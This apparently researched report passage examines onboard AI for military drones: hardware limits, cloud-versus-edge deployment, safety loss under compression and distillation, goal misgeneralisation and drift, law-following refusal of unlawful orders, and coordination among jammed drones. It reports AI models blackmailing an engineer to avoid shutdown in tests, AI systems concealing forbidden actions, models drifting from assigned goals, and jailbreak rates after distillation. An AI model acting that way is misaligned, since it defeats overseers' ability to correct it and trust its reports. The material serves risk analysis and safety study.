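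Cables and relays therefore suit missions where human judgement is worth the extra weight, equipment or staff. Onboard guidance suits short attacks on targets that people have already checked. Many units will need both, because even a good link can fail during the dive.

### What fits on a drone

A more capable onboard model might handle the decisions about purpose that current drones can't, but it is hard to fit one into a small machine and get an answer in time. A model needs memory for its parameters, the numbers set during training. At half a byte each, 8 billion parameters take up 4 gigabytes, which would fit on a board with 8 gigabytes of memory, but a trillion would take up 500 gigabytes.

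Speed is a separate limit. A board running a typical language model has to read the model's active parameters for each word fragment it produces. If the board reads 100 gigabytes a second and those parameters take up 4 gigabytes, each fragment takes 0.04 seconds, and 150 fragments, or roughly 100 words of reasoning, take six seconds. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 120 metres in that time. An image-recognition network with a few million parameters can process many frames a second, but it can't work out why a commander wanted the launchers found.

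*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, published in November 2026 by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, examines the trade-off between small, specialised models and large, general-purpose ones. Small models respond quickly but can't handle many complex battlefield decisions. Large models can reason about context, but they are too slow for many fast tasks and have not proved reliable in changing conditions. They also usually need computers outside the drone, so they depend on a link that an enemy can jam.

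GovAI expects that systems as capable as today's frontier AI will take at least one to three years to fit on most drones, if current hardware limits and efficiency trends continue. This estimate covers when a drone could carry such a model, not whether the model would fly well or make sound decisions quickly enough. Larger and more expensive drones will probably carry such models first, while mass-produced ones keep simpler software.

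The best models will also improve during those years. A drone in 2029 might carry a model as capable as the best one in 2026, but its central controller could run a much better one. The gap in ability between the two may therefore persist even as both improve. Shrinking a model to fit the drone may also change other properties of the model besides its ability.

GovAI recommends that the US military keep training large numbers of pilots while it prepares for rapid progress. It expects armies to use less reliable autonomy sooner where the stakes are lower, such as on unarmed missions or in areas without civilians or friendly troops. Starting with these missions is a sensible way to gain experience, but people may enter an empty area after the drone launches.

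### Does it matter where the model runs?

In February 2026, the question of where AI models run became part of a dispute between AI companies and the Pentagon. Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons and lists cloud-only deployment as one of the safeguards.

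OpenAI argues that its models can't power a fully autonomous weapon, because it provides them only through the cloud and such a weapon needs a model at the edge to keep working without a connection. Cloud deployment also lets the company run and update classifiers, which are programs that check how customers use its models. Cleared employees provide further oversight.

Anthropic reportedly found the distinction between cloud and edge less convincing. *The Atlantic*, as quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, described its view that the divide is "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can belong to networks that include cloud data centres, and armies will want to keep them connected to the most powerful models for as long as possible. This account is second-hand, but the technical argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's exact wording.

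OpenAI is right about a drone whose link has failed completely, because a model in a distant data centre can't identify a launcher for it or tell it to fire. Keeping the model in the cloud also lets the company keep some control, since it can change the model's safeguards or withdraw access. It would have far less control over copies on thousands of drones, any of which an enemy might capture.

A weapon can be autonomous even while its link works. Under the Pentagon's directive, autonomy depends on whether a person selects the target, not on where the computer is. A cloud model could select a vehicle and send the vehicle's position to a drone, whose small onboard program would complete the attack. If the link failed during the last kilometre, the drone would still be attacking the vehicle the cloud model had selected.

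The cloud model could also do its work before the outage. In the launcher example, it might choose the three search areas, rank the possible targets and write the drones' orders. A much simpler model could take over when the jamming began. Where a model runs affects whether it can make new decisions during an outage, but doesn't limit how much its earlier decisions can shape the attack.

Computers can also be usefully placed between a data centre and a drone. TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection not assuming more connectivity* describes computing containers that armies can deploy at the front. A drone that loses its connection to the public cloud might still reach a container over a short radio link. Labelling the container "cloud" or "edge" would say little about whether a person was supervising an attack.

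OpenAI's other safeguards have to cover these cases, but they also have gaps. According to *Transformer*, a source familiar with the companies' negotiations told *The Verge* that classifiers could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to strike. The published contract forbids OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This is narrower than the company's general promise, because the current directive allows some autonomous weapons. OpenAI says later changes in law or policy would not loosen the contract's terms, because they refer to present laws and policies, but this does not make the present rules stricter.

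On balance, Anthropic's reported argument better describes the whole system, while OpenAI's better describes one drone during a complete outage. Cloud-only deployment usefully limits what a supplier's model can do after the link fails, but it can't ensure that a person chose the target before then.

One supplier's refusal doesn't keep language models off drones. GovAI warns that if American companies won't support edge deployment, the US military may have to choose between weaker domestic models and Chinese ones whose parameters anyone can download. It asks the companies to weigh that risk against the danger of speeding up autonomous weapons. Russian developers already adapt downloadable American, French and Chinese models for military use, according to Bondar, and they don't need an agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic to do it.

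## How a field unit's goals can differ from its controller's

A developer who puts a downloadable model on a drone usually has to shrink the model and may retrain it for the job. The drone then carries a different model from the one directing the operation, and the drone's model has its own faults.

### Four combinations

The table judges both machines by what the people in charge lawfully want, using the search for missile launchers as the example.

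| | Sound drone | Misaligned drone |
|---|---|---|
| Sound controller | The drone looks for launchers and takes care not to harm villagers. It can still make mistakes because it lacks information. | The order is right, but the drone chases any long vehicle under netting. |
| Misaligned controller | The controller orders an attack on a refugee camp. The drone refuses, if it recognises the camp. | The drone attacks the camp, and may add errors of its own. |

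A drone that simply obeys every order counts as misaligned here, although under a sound controller nobody would notice.

Losing the link adds the most risk when a misaligned drone is working under a sound controller. Suppose one in 50 of the drone's decisions is badly wrong, and the controller catches nine out of ten of these while the link works. One decision in 500 then does harm. When the link drops, one in 50 does, although the drone has not changed. A record of safe supervised flights may therefore owe more to the controller than to the drone.

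Engineers can test the controller and establish that it chooses sensible goals and writes sensible orders, but still know very little about how the drone's model will interpret those orders over a smoky forest. The drone's goals can come to differ from the controller's when developers shrink the drone's model, when they train it, or during the mission.

### Shrinking the model

The 8-billion-parameter model described earlier fits into 4 gigabytes only if each parameter is stored in 4 bits. Developers commonly start from 16 bits, so they have to round the numbers off (quantisation). They can also delete parameters that seem unimportant (pruning) or train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" (distillation). These methods are designed to preserve the model's abilities. Researchers have recently measured how these methods affect its safety training, often by counting how many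 harmful requests the model refuses.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 compressed versions of six small language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, with the least compressed version of each. In nine of the 45, refusals fell by between 12 and 68 percentage points while text quality held roughly steady or improved. In the worst case, a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, refusals fell by 68 percentage points while the quality score rose by 8.5 points. A developer who checked only quality would have approved it. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a model refused a plain request for a phishing message at 16 bits but wrote a complete one at 4 bits.

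Compression doesn't always do this much damage. Seven of Kadadekar's nine bad cases came from two popular 4-bit methods, while another method at 5 bits changed refusal rates by less than 3 points. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes strengthened refusals and 4-bit versions sometimes stayed as trustworthy as the original. Vision-language models, which interpret images as well as text, are closer to what a drone needs. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that 4-bit rounding preserved these models' refusals better than pruning, which caused a sharp change once it removed somewhere between 30 and 50 percent of the parameters.

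A model's tendency to admit ignorance may matter more on a drone than its tendency to refuse requests. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested three models on questions about people, some of which lacked the information needed to answer. When quantized to 3 bits, the models became 17.4 percent less likely to choose "unknown". A drone with the same fault might report the people beside a launcher as its crew when the image doesn't show whether they are.

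Average accuracy can hide such changes. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study in which quantisation flipped 5 to 13.6 percent of answers between right and wrong, although overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percent. For example, a model that classified 900 of 1,000 images correctly before compression might get 890 right afterwards, having lost 55 it used to get right and gained 45 it used to get wrong. If the 55 are mostly pictures of civilians, the small drop in accuracy conceals a serious problem. The same paper cites another study in which answers the model had been unsure of were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones.

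Distilling the sound controller into the drone, so that the small model learns to imitate the large one, is an obvious remedy that can also weaken safety training. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used three pairs of models, with teachers of 7 to 9 billion parameters and students of 2 to 3 billion. Each student had already learned to refuse harmful requests. The researchers then trained it to imitate its teacher on harmless instructions, once in plain text and once in the chat format that such models normally use, which marks who is speaking.

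| Student model and test | Harmful requests obeyed before distillation | After distillation in plain text | After distillation in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12% | 30% | 40% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 18% | 18% | 31% |

The chat format also produced the most useful students, so a developer who looked only at usefulness would have picked the least safe version. Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the format on the student's side. Their figures fit that explanation poorly, because in both models they checked, the chat format did little harm unless it was used for both the student and the teacher.

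A teacher's minor faults can also grow in the student. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that attempts to trick the teacher into a harmful answer succeeded 3.1 percent of the time, and suggests that distillation turned such small imperfections into notable failures. A controller that is sound enough to direct an operation under supervision may therefore still be a poor teacher for a drone that will operate unsupervised.

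Most drones in use today run image-recognition networks that nobody trained to refuse anything, so these percentages don't apply to them directly, but they do give developers a reason to test the exact version that will fly instead of the larger model it came from. Kadadekar also tried to identify the dangerous versions from the models' internal workings, with little success. Changes in how the models worded their refusals were a better warning sign, but the only direct evidence came from giving each version harmful requests and tallying its responses.

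### Learning the wrong goal

Even an uncompressed model can learn the wrong goal from good examples. It performs well in training but competently pursues something else in new conditions, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known demonstration, using a simple video game called CoinRun.

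In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level full of gaps and monsters, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers tested the trained program on levels where they had moved the coin, it often ran past the coin to the end of the level, still dodging monsters skilfully. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so the researchers could not have told from the program's score which goal it had learned. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the mistake less common.

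Another of their games rewarded a program for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it always made sense to collect every key in sight. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the program kept collecting keys it couldn't use. A drone could similarly learn to pursue a means to its goal, such as keeping a vehicle in view, for its own sake.

A lost link can reveal that a machine learned a different goal from the one its developers intended. In a hypothetical case, developers train a drone's model in a simulator where the link always works. For each possible attack, the simulated controller sends either approval or a message to stop. The model might learn to wait for approval, or to attack unless told to stop. Both rules produce the same behaviour on every training flight. When jamming cuts the link, neither message arrives, and a drone that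 learned the second rule will attack.

Cutting the link at random during some training flights could expose the difference, much as moving the coin did. But developers can vary only the conditions they think of, and a real outage may combine several changes, such as jammed satellite navigation, smoke and an hour-old order.

In experiments with larger models, good behaviour did not always extend beyond the kinds of situations used in training. Anthropic taught its Claude 4 models to behave well mostly through ordinary conversations. In fictional tests where the models could act through software tools, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that in situations this training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, which included many stories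 about dangerous AI. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

The researchers tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations very similar to those in the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much of this text it fell to about 1 percent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI only advised people on their own dilemmas, achieved the same result with about one twenty-eighth of the text and also improved behaviour in a separate, broader audit. Training on close copies of the test had improved the test score without improving behaviour in such audits, so it could leave the problem undetected.

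This suggests that a developer should train a drone's planning model on the reasons for its limits and on widely varied situations, as well as on thousands of correct flights. The experiments used Anthropic's own models and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues don't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests missed. The models were also far larger than most drones can carry.

Kutasov and colleagues also seem to have had more success than usual. Lindsey (2026), writing for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often carries over poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow settings. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many methods and reported that some of the obvious ones barely worked. A military contractor that has to retrain a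 small model every time the enemy changes its camouflage will probably get the usual, weaker result.

Lindsey also warns that the newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Investigators who recover a drone's log may therefore find an accurate record of its actions but a written explanation that leaves out the real cause. For this reason, Lindsey's team inspects a model's internal activity. A drone could carry a simple monitor of that kind, although it would use some of the drone's scarce onboard computing power.

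### Drifting away from the right goal

A model can also start with the right goal and gradually drift from it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by putting four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model received a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, and traded over several financial quarters. News reports and emails from investors pushed it towards the opposing goal of profit, without telling it to change goals.

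The researchers measured drift by comparing how the model spent its budget with and without this pressure. If it normally put 80 percent into low-emission companies but only 60 percent under pressure, it scored 0.2. When the goal was stated plainly, the models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 if told to cut emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 if told to maximise profit. Firmer instructions to completely ignore the competing goal removed most of the drift.

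In a harder test, the researchers told the models to pursue profit temporarily as a step towards cutting emissions, and to switch back when the fund met a certain condition. The models drifted more the longer the temporary phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet held almost perfectly to its goal even after 64. The models were generally worse at selling shares they no longer needed than at buying the right ones.

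To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so the passage of time was not the main cause. Drift increased again when they filled the phase with examples of the model giving nonsense replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though many of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

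This result affects the calculation of how much discretion to delegate, which assumed that a drone's bias grows by a fixed amount every minute. If drift comes mainly from what the drone has been doing, one that circles for an hour may drift less than one that spends ten minutes on a temporary task. A drone with a language model on board might follow a launcher for the two minutes it is allowed and then fail to return to the search, because its recent history is of following the launcher. An ordinary timer that ends the pursuit would help more than a limit on the mission's length.

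Newer models resist drift better, but they can pick it up from others. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with models that included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, showed practically no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini adopted its behaviour and usually moved further from the goal. Some others could state the correct goal but didn't sell the shares that conflicted with it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all the takeover tests.

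Clearer instructions explained part of the difference. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the order explicitly required it to use the whole budget, including money already in shares. Menon and colleagues also changed the goal halfway through some runs. Qwen3 and the standard Claude model regularly kept to the old goal, although a version of Claude that reasoned at length before acting usually switched. Another model's history had a different effect in a simulated emergency room, where the models prioritized patients, so the figures from the investment test are a poor guide to other tasks.

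A drone could inherit drift when it takes over another drone's task along with a record of that drone's choices. A central controller could also inherit it when the link returns, if it reads a long log of slightly wrong decisions and continues them. The controller could reduce this risk by assessing the situation from the original order and the drone's sensor data before it reads what the drone decided.

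The direction of drift may depend on what a model learned to value in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that programming agents were much more likely to break an instruction that conflicted with values such as security and privacy than one that supported them. Pressure on the agents and the length of their working history also contributed to the drift.

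*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes having an outside supervisor watch an agent and correct it as it works. Drift is hard to catch because it builds up from steps that each look reasonable, and a check at the end may come after the agent has wasted most of its effort. The proposal suits an agent in a data centre, but a drone has to carry its supervisor on board because a remote one can't reach it when the link fails. A small onboard supervisor may also share the faults of the model it watches.

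### What carries over to drones

The CoinRun result is probably the most relevant to current drones. The program that ran past the coin was a small network that turned images into movements without using language, and a drone's vision software works in a broadly similar way. If every launcher in the training images stands under netting, the software may have learned to find netting instead of launchers.

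The drift experiments apply only to a machine that keeps a history of its own decisions and uses it to make new ones. A simple recognition network has no such history because it judges each image separately. Tracking software can have a cruder form of drift if it updates its stored picture of the target with every frame, since small errors accumulate and the drone can end up following a shadow or a passing bus.

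A drone that uses an onboard language model for planning would be vulnerable to everything described above. Its model would also be smaller and older than the best available, so the weaker models in these experiments are a better guide to its behaviour than the stronger ones. But the experiments were set in investment funds, which don't involve jamming, fuel or civilians, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a drone would behave well over a village.

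### Misreading, overreach and learning

When a drone goes wrong, investigators need to know where its behaviour departed from what it was authorised to do. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) offers a theory for this, but no data. A mandate is the record of what a machine may do on someone's behalf. To act on it, the machine has to translate it into goals, priorities, and rules about what it may and may not do. Ferreira names five places where the result can depart from the mandate, three of which apply even to a drone on its own.

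| Where the loss arises | Example | How to detect or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A misread mandate | The order is to avoid harming villagers. The drone avoids flying near them but hides from enemy fire behind their houses. | Run the order through simulated missions and compare the drone's choices with the commander's. |
| Widened authority | The drone may follow a launcher for 1 km, and follows it for 3. | Have ordinary code enforce the limit, and check the log against it. |
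| Unauthorised learning | After several false alarms over lorries, the drone adjusts itself to ignore people standing beside vehicles. | Freeze the model in flight, or allow only changes that people approved beforehand and can reverse. |

Ferreira measures the loss by comparing the value of what the machine did with the value of the best thing its mandate allowed, both judged from the commander's side:

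loss = V(best permitted action) − V(action taken)

Excessive caution also counts as a loss. A commander might give 10 points to a drone that follows the launcher and reports the people beside it, and 6 to one that only photographs the launcher from the forest. A drone that only takes the photograph then loses 4 points, even if its software rated that as the better choice.

Ferreira counts violations of a limit separately from any benefit they bring. If a drone fires without permission and happens to destroy an empty launcher, the commander may be delighted, but the strike still counts as a violation. This avoids the habit Sonnenberger found in armies of judging disobedience by its results.

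Compression and poor training mostly lead to misread mandates, because the drone starts its mission with a faulty version of its orders. Drift is harder to classify. In the investment experiments, the models' behaviour changed even though their parameters didn't, because their recent history influenced each new decision. Freezing a drone's parameters therefore rules out one kind of learning but not drift. Ferreira's limits on learning also cover memory, so a drone would have to record what it had added to its memory and why. Resetting that memory to the original order from time to time might help, but the drone would forget useful facts such as where the smoke is.

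### Can a narrow machine be dangerously misaligned?

Many engineers would object that alignment is the wrong word for a machine this limited. A drone that recognises vehicles and steers towards them has no plans beyond its flight. It can't deceive its makers or seek power. If it attacks the wrong vehicle, it has a defect, and the ordinary remedies are better images, more testing and a recall.

A machine that carries explosives can do serious harm without broad intelligence, even though the objection is right about deception and the remedies are mostly right. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) deliberately covers only narrow military AI, and still puts alignment first among its five tests of whether a system is ready for use. In its example, the software on a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) has to respect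 a ceasefire or a no-strike zone and must not look for targets beyond its authority, a test the weapon could fail even with excellent aim.

Browne and Bailey point out that the Pentagon's usual scale of technological maturity can miss this. A prototype can score well by working in one realistic demonstration, then fail in conditions absent from its training. They would have testers try to provoke forbidden behaviour in many scenarios and reject any system that showed it. They accept that testing can never fully prove alignment, and that tight limits may make a weapon less effective.

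A small fault does more harm when many machines share it. If each of the roughly 2,200 Molniya-2 drones that Russia reportedly launched in September 2025 had carried software that chose a wrong target once in 1,000 flights, that month would have brought about two wrongful attacks. If the fault appeared only in a certain condition, such as fresh snow, every drone flying in that condition could make the same mistake before anyone had time to ground the rest.

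Onboard software is also becoming less narrow. GovAI expects models as capable as today's best to fit on most drones in one to three years at the earliest. Today's best models already do things that the objection says a drone can't. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden. A drone carrying such a model, out of contact and keeping its own log, would be much harder to investigate than a camera that mistakes lorries for launchers.

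For now, the defect view works well for cheap drones that steer themselves into a chosen target, but it is already doubtful for a machine like the V2U, which nobody can correct in flight.

### Units that refuse unlawful orders

A difference between the drone's goals and the controller's can be dangerous, but it can also protect people if the controller is the one at fault. Soldiers have sometimes protected people this way. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

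Until now, anyone seizing power by force has needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry that machines could remove this obstacle, because a leader with an army of loyal machines would need far fewer people. The danger doesn't require a misaligned AI, since perfectly obedient drones would also serve a leader who breaks the law.

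In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to refuse orders to break the law. They call an agent that would obey such orders an "AI henchman" and consider the problem most pressing where AI agents exercise government power. A drone's software would then check an attack against basic legal limits even if the order came from a properly identified controller. Davidson and colleagues also favour law-following military AI, and arrangements that prevent a few people from controlling it alone.

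The finding about programming agents is somewhat encouraging, since values from training can apparently outweigh an instruction. But an agent that disobeys an unlawful order because of its values may disobey a lawful one for the same reason.

Suppose a controller gives 10,000 attack orders, one of which is unlawful. The drones recognise an unlawful order 90 percent of the time and wrongly refuse 1 percent of lawful ones. They would refuse about 100 lawful attacks for a 90 percent chance of stopping the unlawful one. A commander in a desperate defensive battle might reasonably reject such a check. During a coup, half of the orders might be unlawful, and the same drones would then refuse about 4,500 unlawful attacks and only 50 lawful ones. The value of the check therefore depends heavily on how likely the controller, or whoever has captured it, is to abuse its position.

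Mistaken refusals would be common partly because a drone sees so little. A village that looks inhabited may be empty, and the controller may know it. While the link works, the controller can tell the drone, although a dishonest controller could lie. During an outage, the drone has only its camera and its order. An enemy who learned how the check worked could also trigger a refusal by painting a red cross on the roof of a launcher.

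The most practical way to let a drone refuse an attack would be to start with a few clear prohibitions, because a drone can't reliably judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. These could include bans on attacking hospitals, on attacking people who are surrendering, and on attacking anyone inside the drone's own country unless a lawful authority has approved the operation. The drone would be allowed to withhold force but never to use it against its controller, and it would still accept an order to land after refusing an attack.

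The problems described above would also threaten these limits. Compression could weaken a trained reluctance to attack civilians just as it weakened refusals in language models, and an unlawful controller could try to remove the limits with a software update before the mission. Writing the simplest prohibitions in ordinary code can protect them from compression. Protecting the limits from the controller requires somebody else to hold the keys needed to change them, for example a military court or an inspector who answers to the legislature.

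## Coordination among units cut off together

Jamming that cuts drones off from their controller often leaves them able to reach one another, because they are much closer to each other than to the controller. If all transmitters and antennas are equal, the earlier formula gives two drones 500 metres apart and 2 km from a jammer a jamming-to-signal ratio of (0.5/2)², or about 0.06, well below the 17 that the receiver in the earlier example tolerates. But if two drones are 5 km apart and one is 1 km from the jammer, the ratio at that drone is 25, and it can no longer receive the other's signal. A group that spreads out to search can therefore break into smaller groups that can't contact each other.

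### Planning for drones that see different things

Researchers model this situation as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it by a list of components:

⟨I, S, {A_i}, T, R, {O_i}, O, H, γ⟩

| Symbol | Meaning | In the launcher example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The agents | The four drones |
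| S | The possible states of the world | Where the launchers, villagers and drones are |
| A_i | The actions open to agent i | Search, follow, fly back |
| T | The probability that a joint action turns one state into another | The chance that the launcher drives off while the drones search |
| R | One reward for the whole team | Points for each launcher, however many drones record it |
| O_i | What agent i can observe | One camera's view and any messages that arrive |
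| O | The probability of each set of observations | The chance that smoke hides the launcher from drone 2 |
| H, γ | The number of steps, and the discount on later rewards | Ten minutes of searching |

Each drone has a local policy, π_i, which picks its next action from the history of what that drone has done and seen: a_i = π_i(h_i). The planner looks for the set of local policies with the highest expected team reward:

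max E[ Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_t) ], summed over the H steps

All the drones share one reward, so they have no conflicting goals. The difficulty comes entirely from their different information.

A controller that sees the whole state can plan backwards from the last step. With 100 possible states, 16 joint actions and five steps, it has 8,000 combinations, which a computer can easily evaluate. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning is far harder for two or more agents with separate information. No method can always find the best plan in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and in the worst case the time probably grows doubly exponentially. For example, a drone with two actions and two possible observations at each step has about 2 billion possible policies over five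 steps, and a 308-digit number of them over ten.

The planner can't work out each drone's policy separately, because a drone's best response to what it has seen depends on what the other drones would do in response to anything they might have seen. With three or more drones, the problem is just as hard even if their combined observations reveal the whole state. If the drones could share everything they saw, they would face the easy problem, so the added difficulty comes entirely from the broken links.

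The proof concerns the best possible plan in the worst case, but four drones on a short search can manage with a plan that is just good. Links also tend to drop and return, so *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) models communication that works with some probability, from no contact to full contact, and applies the model to a medical evacuation.

### Training together and acting apart

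Developers usually avoid exact planning and train the machines as a team. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes centralised training with decentralised execution as the dominant approach to cooperative learning. During training, often in a simulator, the software can use the whole state and every drone's actions. In one common version, a program called a critic estimates the value of each joint action, and its estimates shape the drones' policies. Each policy uses only what its own drone can observe, and the drones do not use the critic in flight.

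The name resembles the US Air Force's formula of centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution, and the two ideas have something in common. Amato traces the idea to research on teams in the 1950s, in which a planner solves the problem for the whole team and then gives each member a part. Drones that have trained together can also anticipate one another without signals, as Beatty wanted his captains to do.

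But a critic doesn't direct the drones during a mission, even if every link works, whereas an air commander and the headquarters below him keep directing operations while the crews are flying. Training also gives the drones no commander's intent to fall back on, only habits that suit their partners' habits in the simulated situations. If a replacement drone arrives with different software, the others may rely on it to do something it never does.

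### When the four drones split

Suppose a ridge cuts communication between drones 1 and 2 on one side and drones 3 and 4 on the other at minute 13. The drones in each pair can still exchange messages with each other. At minute 14, drone 2 detects the launcher on the track and follows it. A minute later, drone 3 detects the same launcher from the other side. It has no report of a launcher there, so it records a new one and follows it too. No drone is now searching the forest, and the controller may later receive reports of two launchers. If the drones could fire, the second one to fire might hit the wreck as villagers arrived to help.

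A rule meant to keep two drones from taking the same target can result in neither taking it. Suppose the rule leaves a launcher to the closest drone, and each drone judges which is closest from the last positions it received. Drones 2 and 4 both see the launcher, but each has an old position for the other and calculates that the other is closer, so both return to their searches and the launcher drives away.

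The better rule depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose each pair has a 70 percent chance of seeing the launcher, independently of the other.

| Rule | One pair follows | Both pairs follow | Neither follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow any launcher you see | 42% | 49% | 9% |
| Only drones 1 and 2 may follow | 70% | 0% | 30% |

The first rule suits a search, where a duplicate photograph wastes only a few minutes. The second is safer if the drones are armed and free to fire, because a duplicate attack could kill people.

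An unreliable link between the pairs would help, but could never make them certain of each other's plans. Computer scientists study this as the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals must attack together and their messengers may not arrive. General A proposes to attack at dawn but won't move without knowing that B got the message. B sends a confirmation but can't tell whether it arrived, so B needs one too, and no number of confirmations is enough.

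Halpern and Moses prove in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that the generals need common knowledge of the attack. Each must know about it, know that the other knows, and so on without limit. *Common knowledge revisited* explains that if neither general would attack without hearing from the other, and any message may fail, they can rule out a lone attack only by never attacking. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), the generals' problem was the first in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

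A small risk of disagreement between drones is usually acceptable. If each message has a 50% chance of arriving, independently of the others, ten copies will all fail only about once in 1,000 attempts. But jamming can block all ten at once, so the real risk may be much higher. Agreeing on a rule before take-off, such as that every drone leaves at minute 22, avoids this problem because it requires only working clocks.

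### Four ways to divide the work

| Method | What happens when the group splits into two pairs | Cost when messages fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles, such as searcher, follower and messenger | Each drone continues in its role | If a drone crashes, its role stays empty and the others don't know |
| Voting | If a decision needs three of the four votes, neither pair can make one. If only drones in contact count, both can | Either no decision or two conflicting ones |
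| An elected leader, such as the lowest-numbered drone in contact | Each pair elects its own leader | Two leaders may assign the same task. A one-way failure can also make a drone replace a leader that is still working |
| Prearranged areas | Each drone keeps to its own area | Nobody helps an overloaded drone or covers for a lost one, and targets cross boundaries |

Under the AULA scheme described earlier, a drone elected to replace a lost controller could not give the others more authority than it held itself.

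Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, compared several ways of sharing tasks in simulated rescue missions. Ten drones had to deliver supplies to 30 places, each by a deadline, in an area 10 km across. The figures show the percentage of reachable tasks that the drones completed.

| Method | Full contact | Radio range of 250 m |
|---|---|---|
| Global planning before departure | 90% | 25% |
| Auction before departure | 82% | 59% |
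| Auction repeated during flight | Not tested | 71% |
| Prearranged areas | Not tested | 72% |
| Liu and Zhang's method | 88% | 79% |

Global planning did best with full contact and worst without it, because it depended most on complete information. Prearranged areas did about as well as a continuing auction, although the drones wasted more distance on tasks that others completed first. Liu and Zhang combine prearranged areas with an auction. Their drones bid for tasks as they fly, but favour those near their starting positions and keep any task they have almost reached. Drones from anywhere can take a neglected task that is close to its deadline. When half of all messages failed, these drones completed almost as many tasks as before but wasted about 17 percent more distance.

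All the methods would probably perform worse in a real search than in these simulations. Every simulated drone knew where the initial tasks were and had an accurate clock, and none crashed. Drones looking for launchers don't know where their tasks are, and the enemy will try to shoot the drones down.

Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, deals with crashes. A plan with fixed assignments needs a count of the surviving drones, which nobody has, since a destroyed drone sends no farewell message. In Horaira's simulations, each drone claims a position in a formation and keeps renewing its claim. If renewals stop, the claim loses half its strength in each fixed period, h:

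strength = starting strength × 2^(−age/h)

The others ignore the claim after seven such periods. If h were 10 seconds, a destroyed drone's position would become free after about 70 seconds.

Drones also pass on their neighbours' claims, so an old claim could keep circulating. Each claim therefore carries the time of its last renewal, which a neighbour can't update by repeating the claim. If two drones claim the same position, both apply the same rule: the clearly stronger claim wins, with ties going to the closer drone and then to the one with the lower number. When half the drones disappeared without warning, the rest restored the formation in 96 to 100 percent of runs at normal difficulty. A simpler auction that used the same expiring claims repaired the formation faster, so the expiry probably matters more than the rest of Horaira's method.

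A drone's claim expires whether the drone has been destroyed or has only lost contact behind a ridge. After 70 seconds of silence, each pair in the launcher example would treat the other pair's areas as free and start searching them. This is reasonable for searching but a poor way to allocate strikes, because both pairs could claim the same strike.

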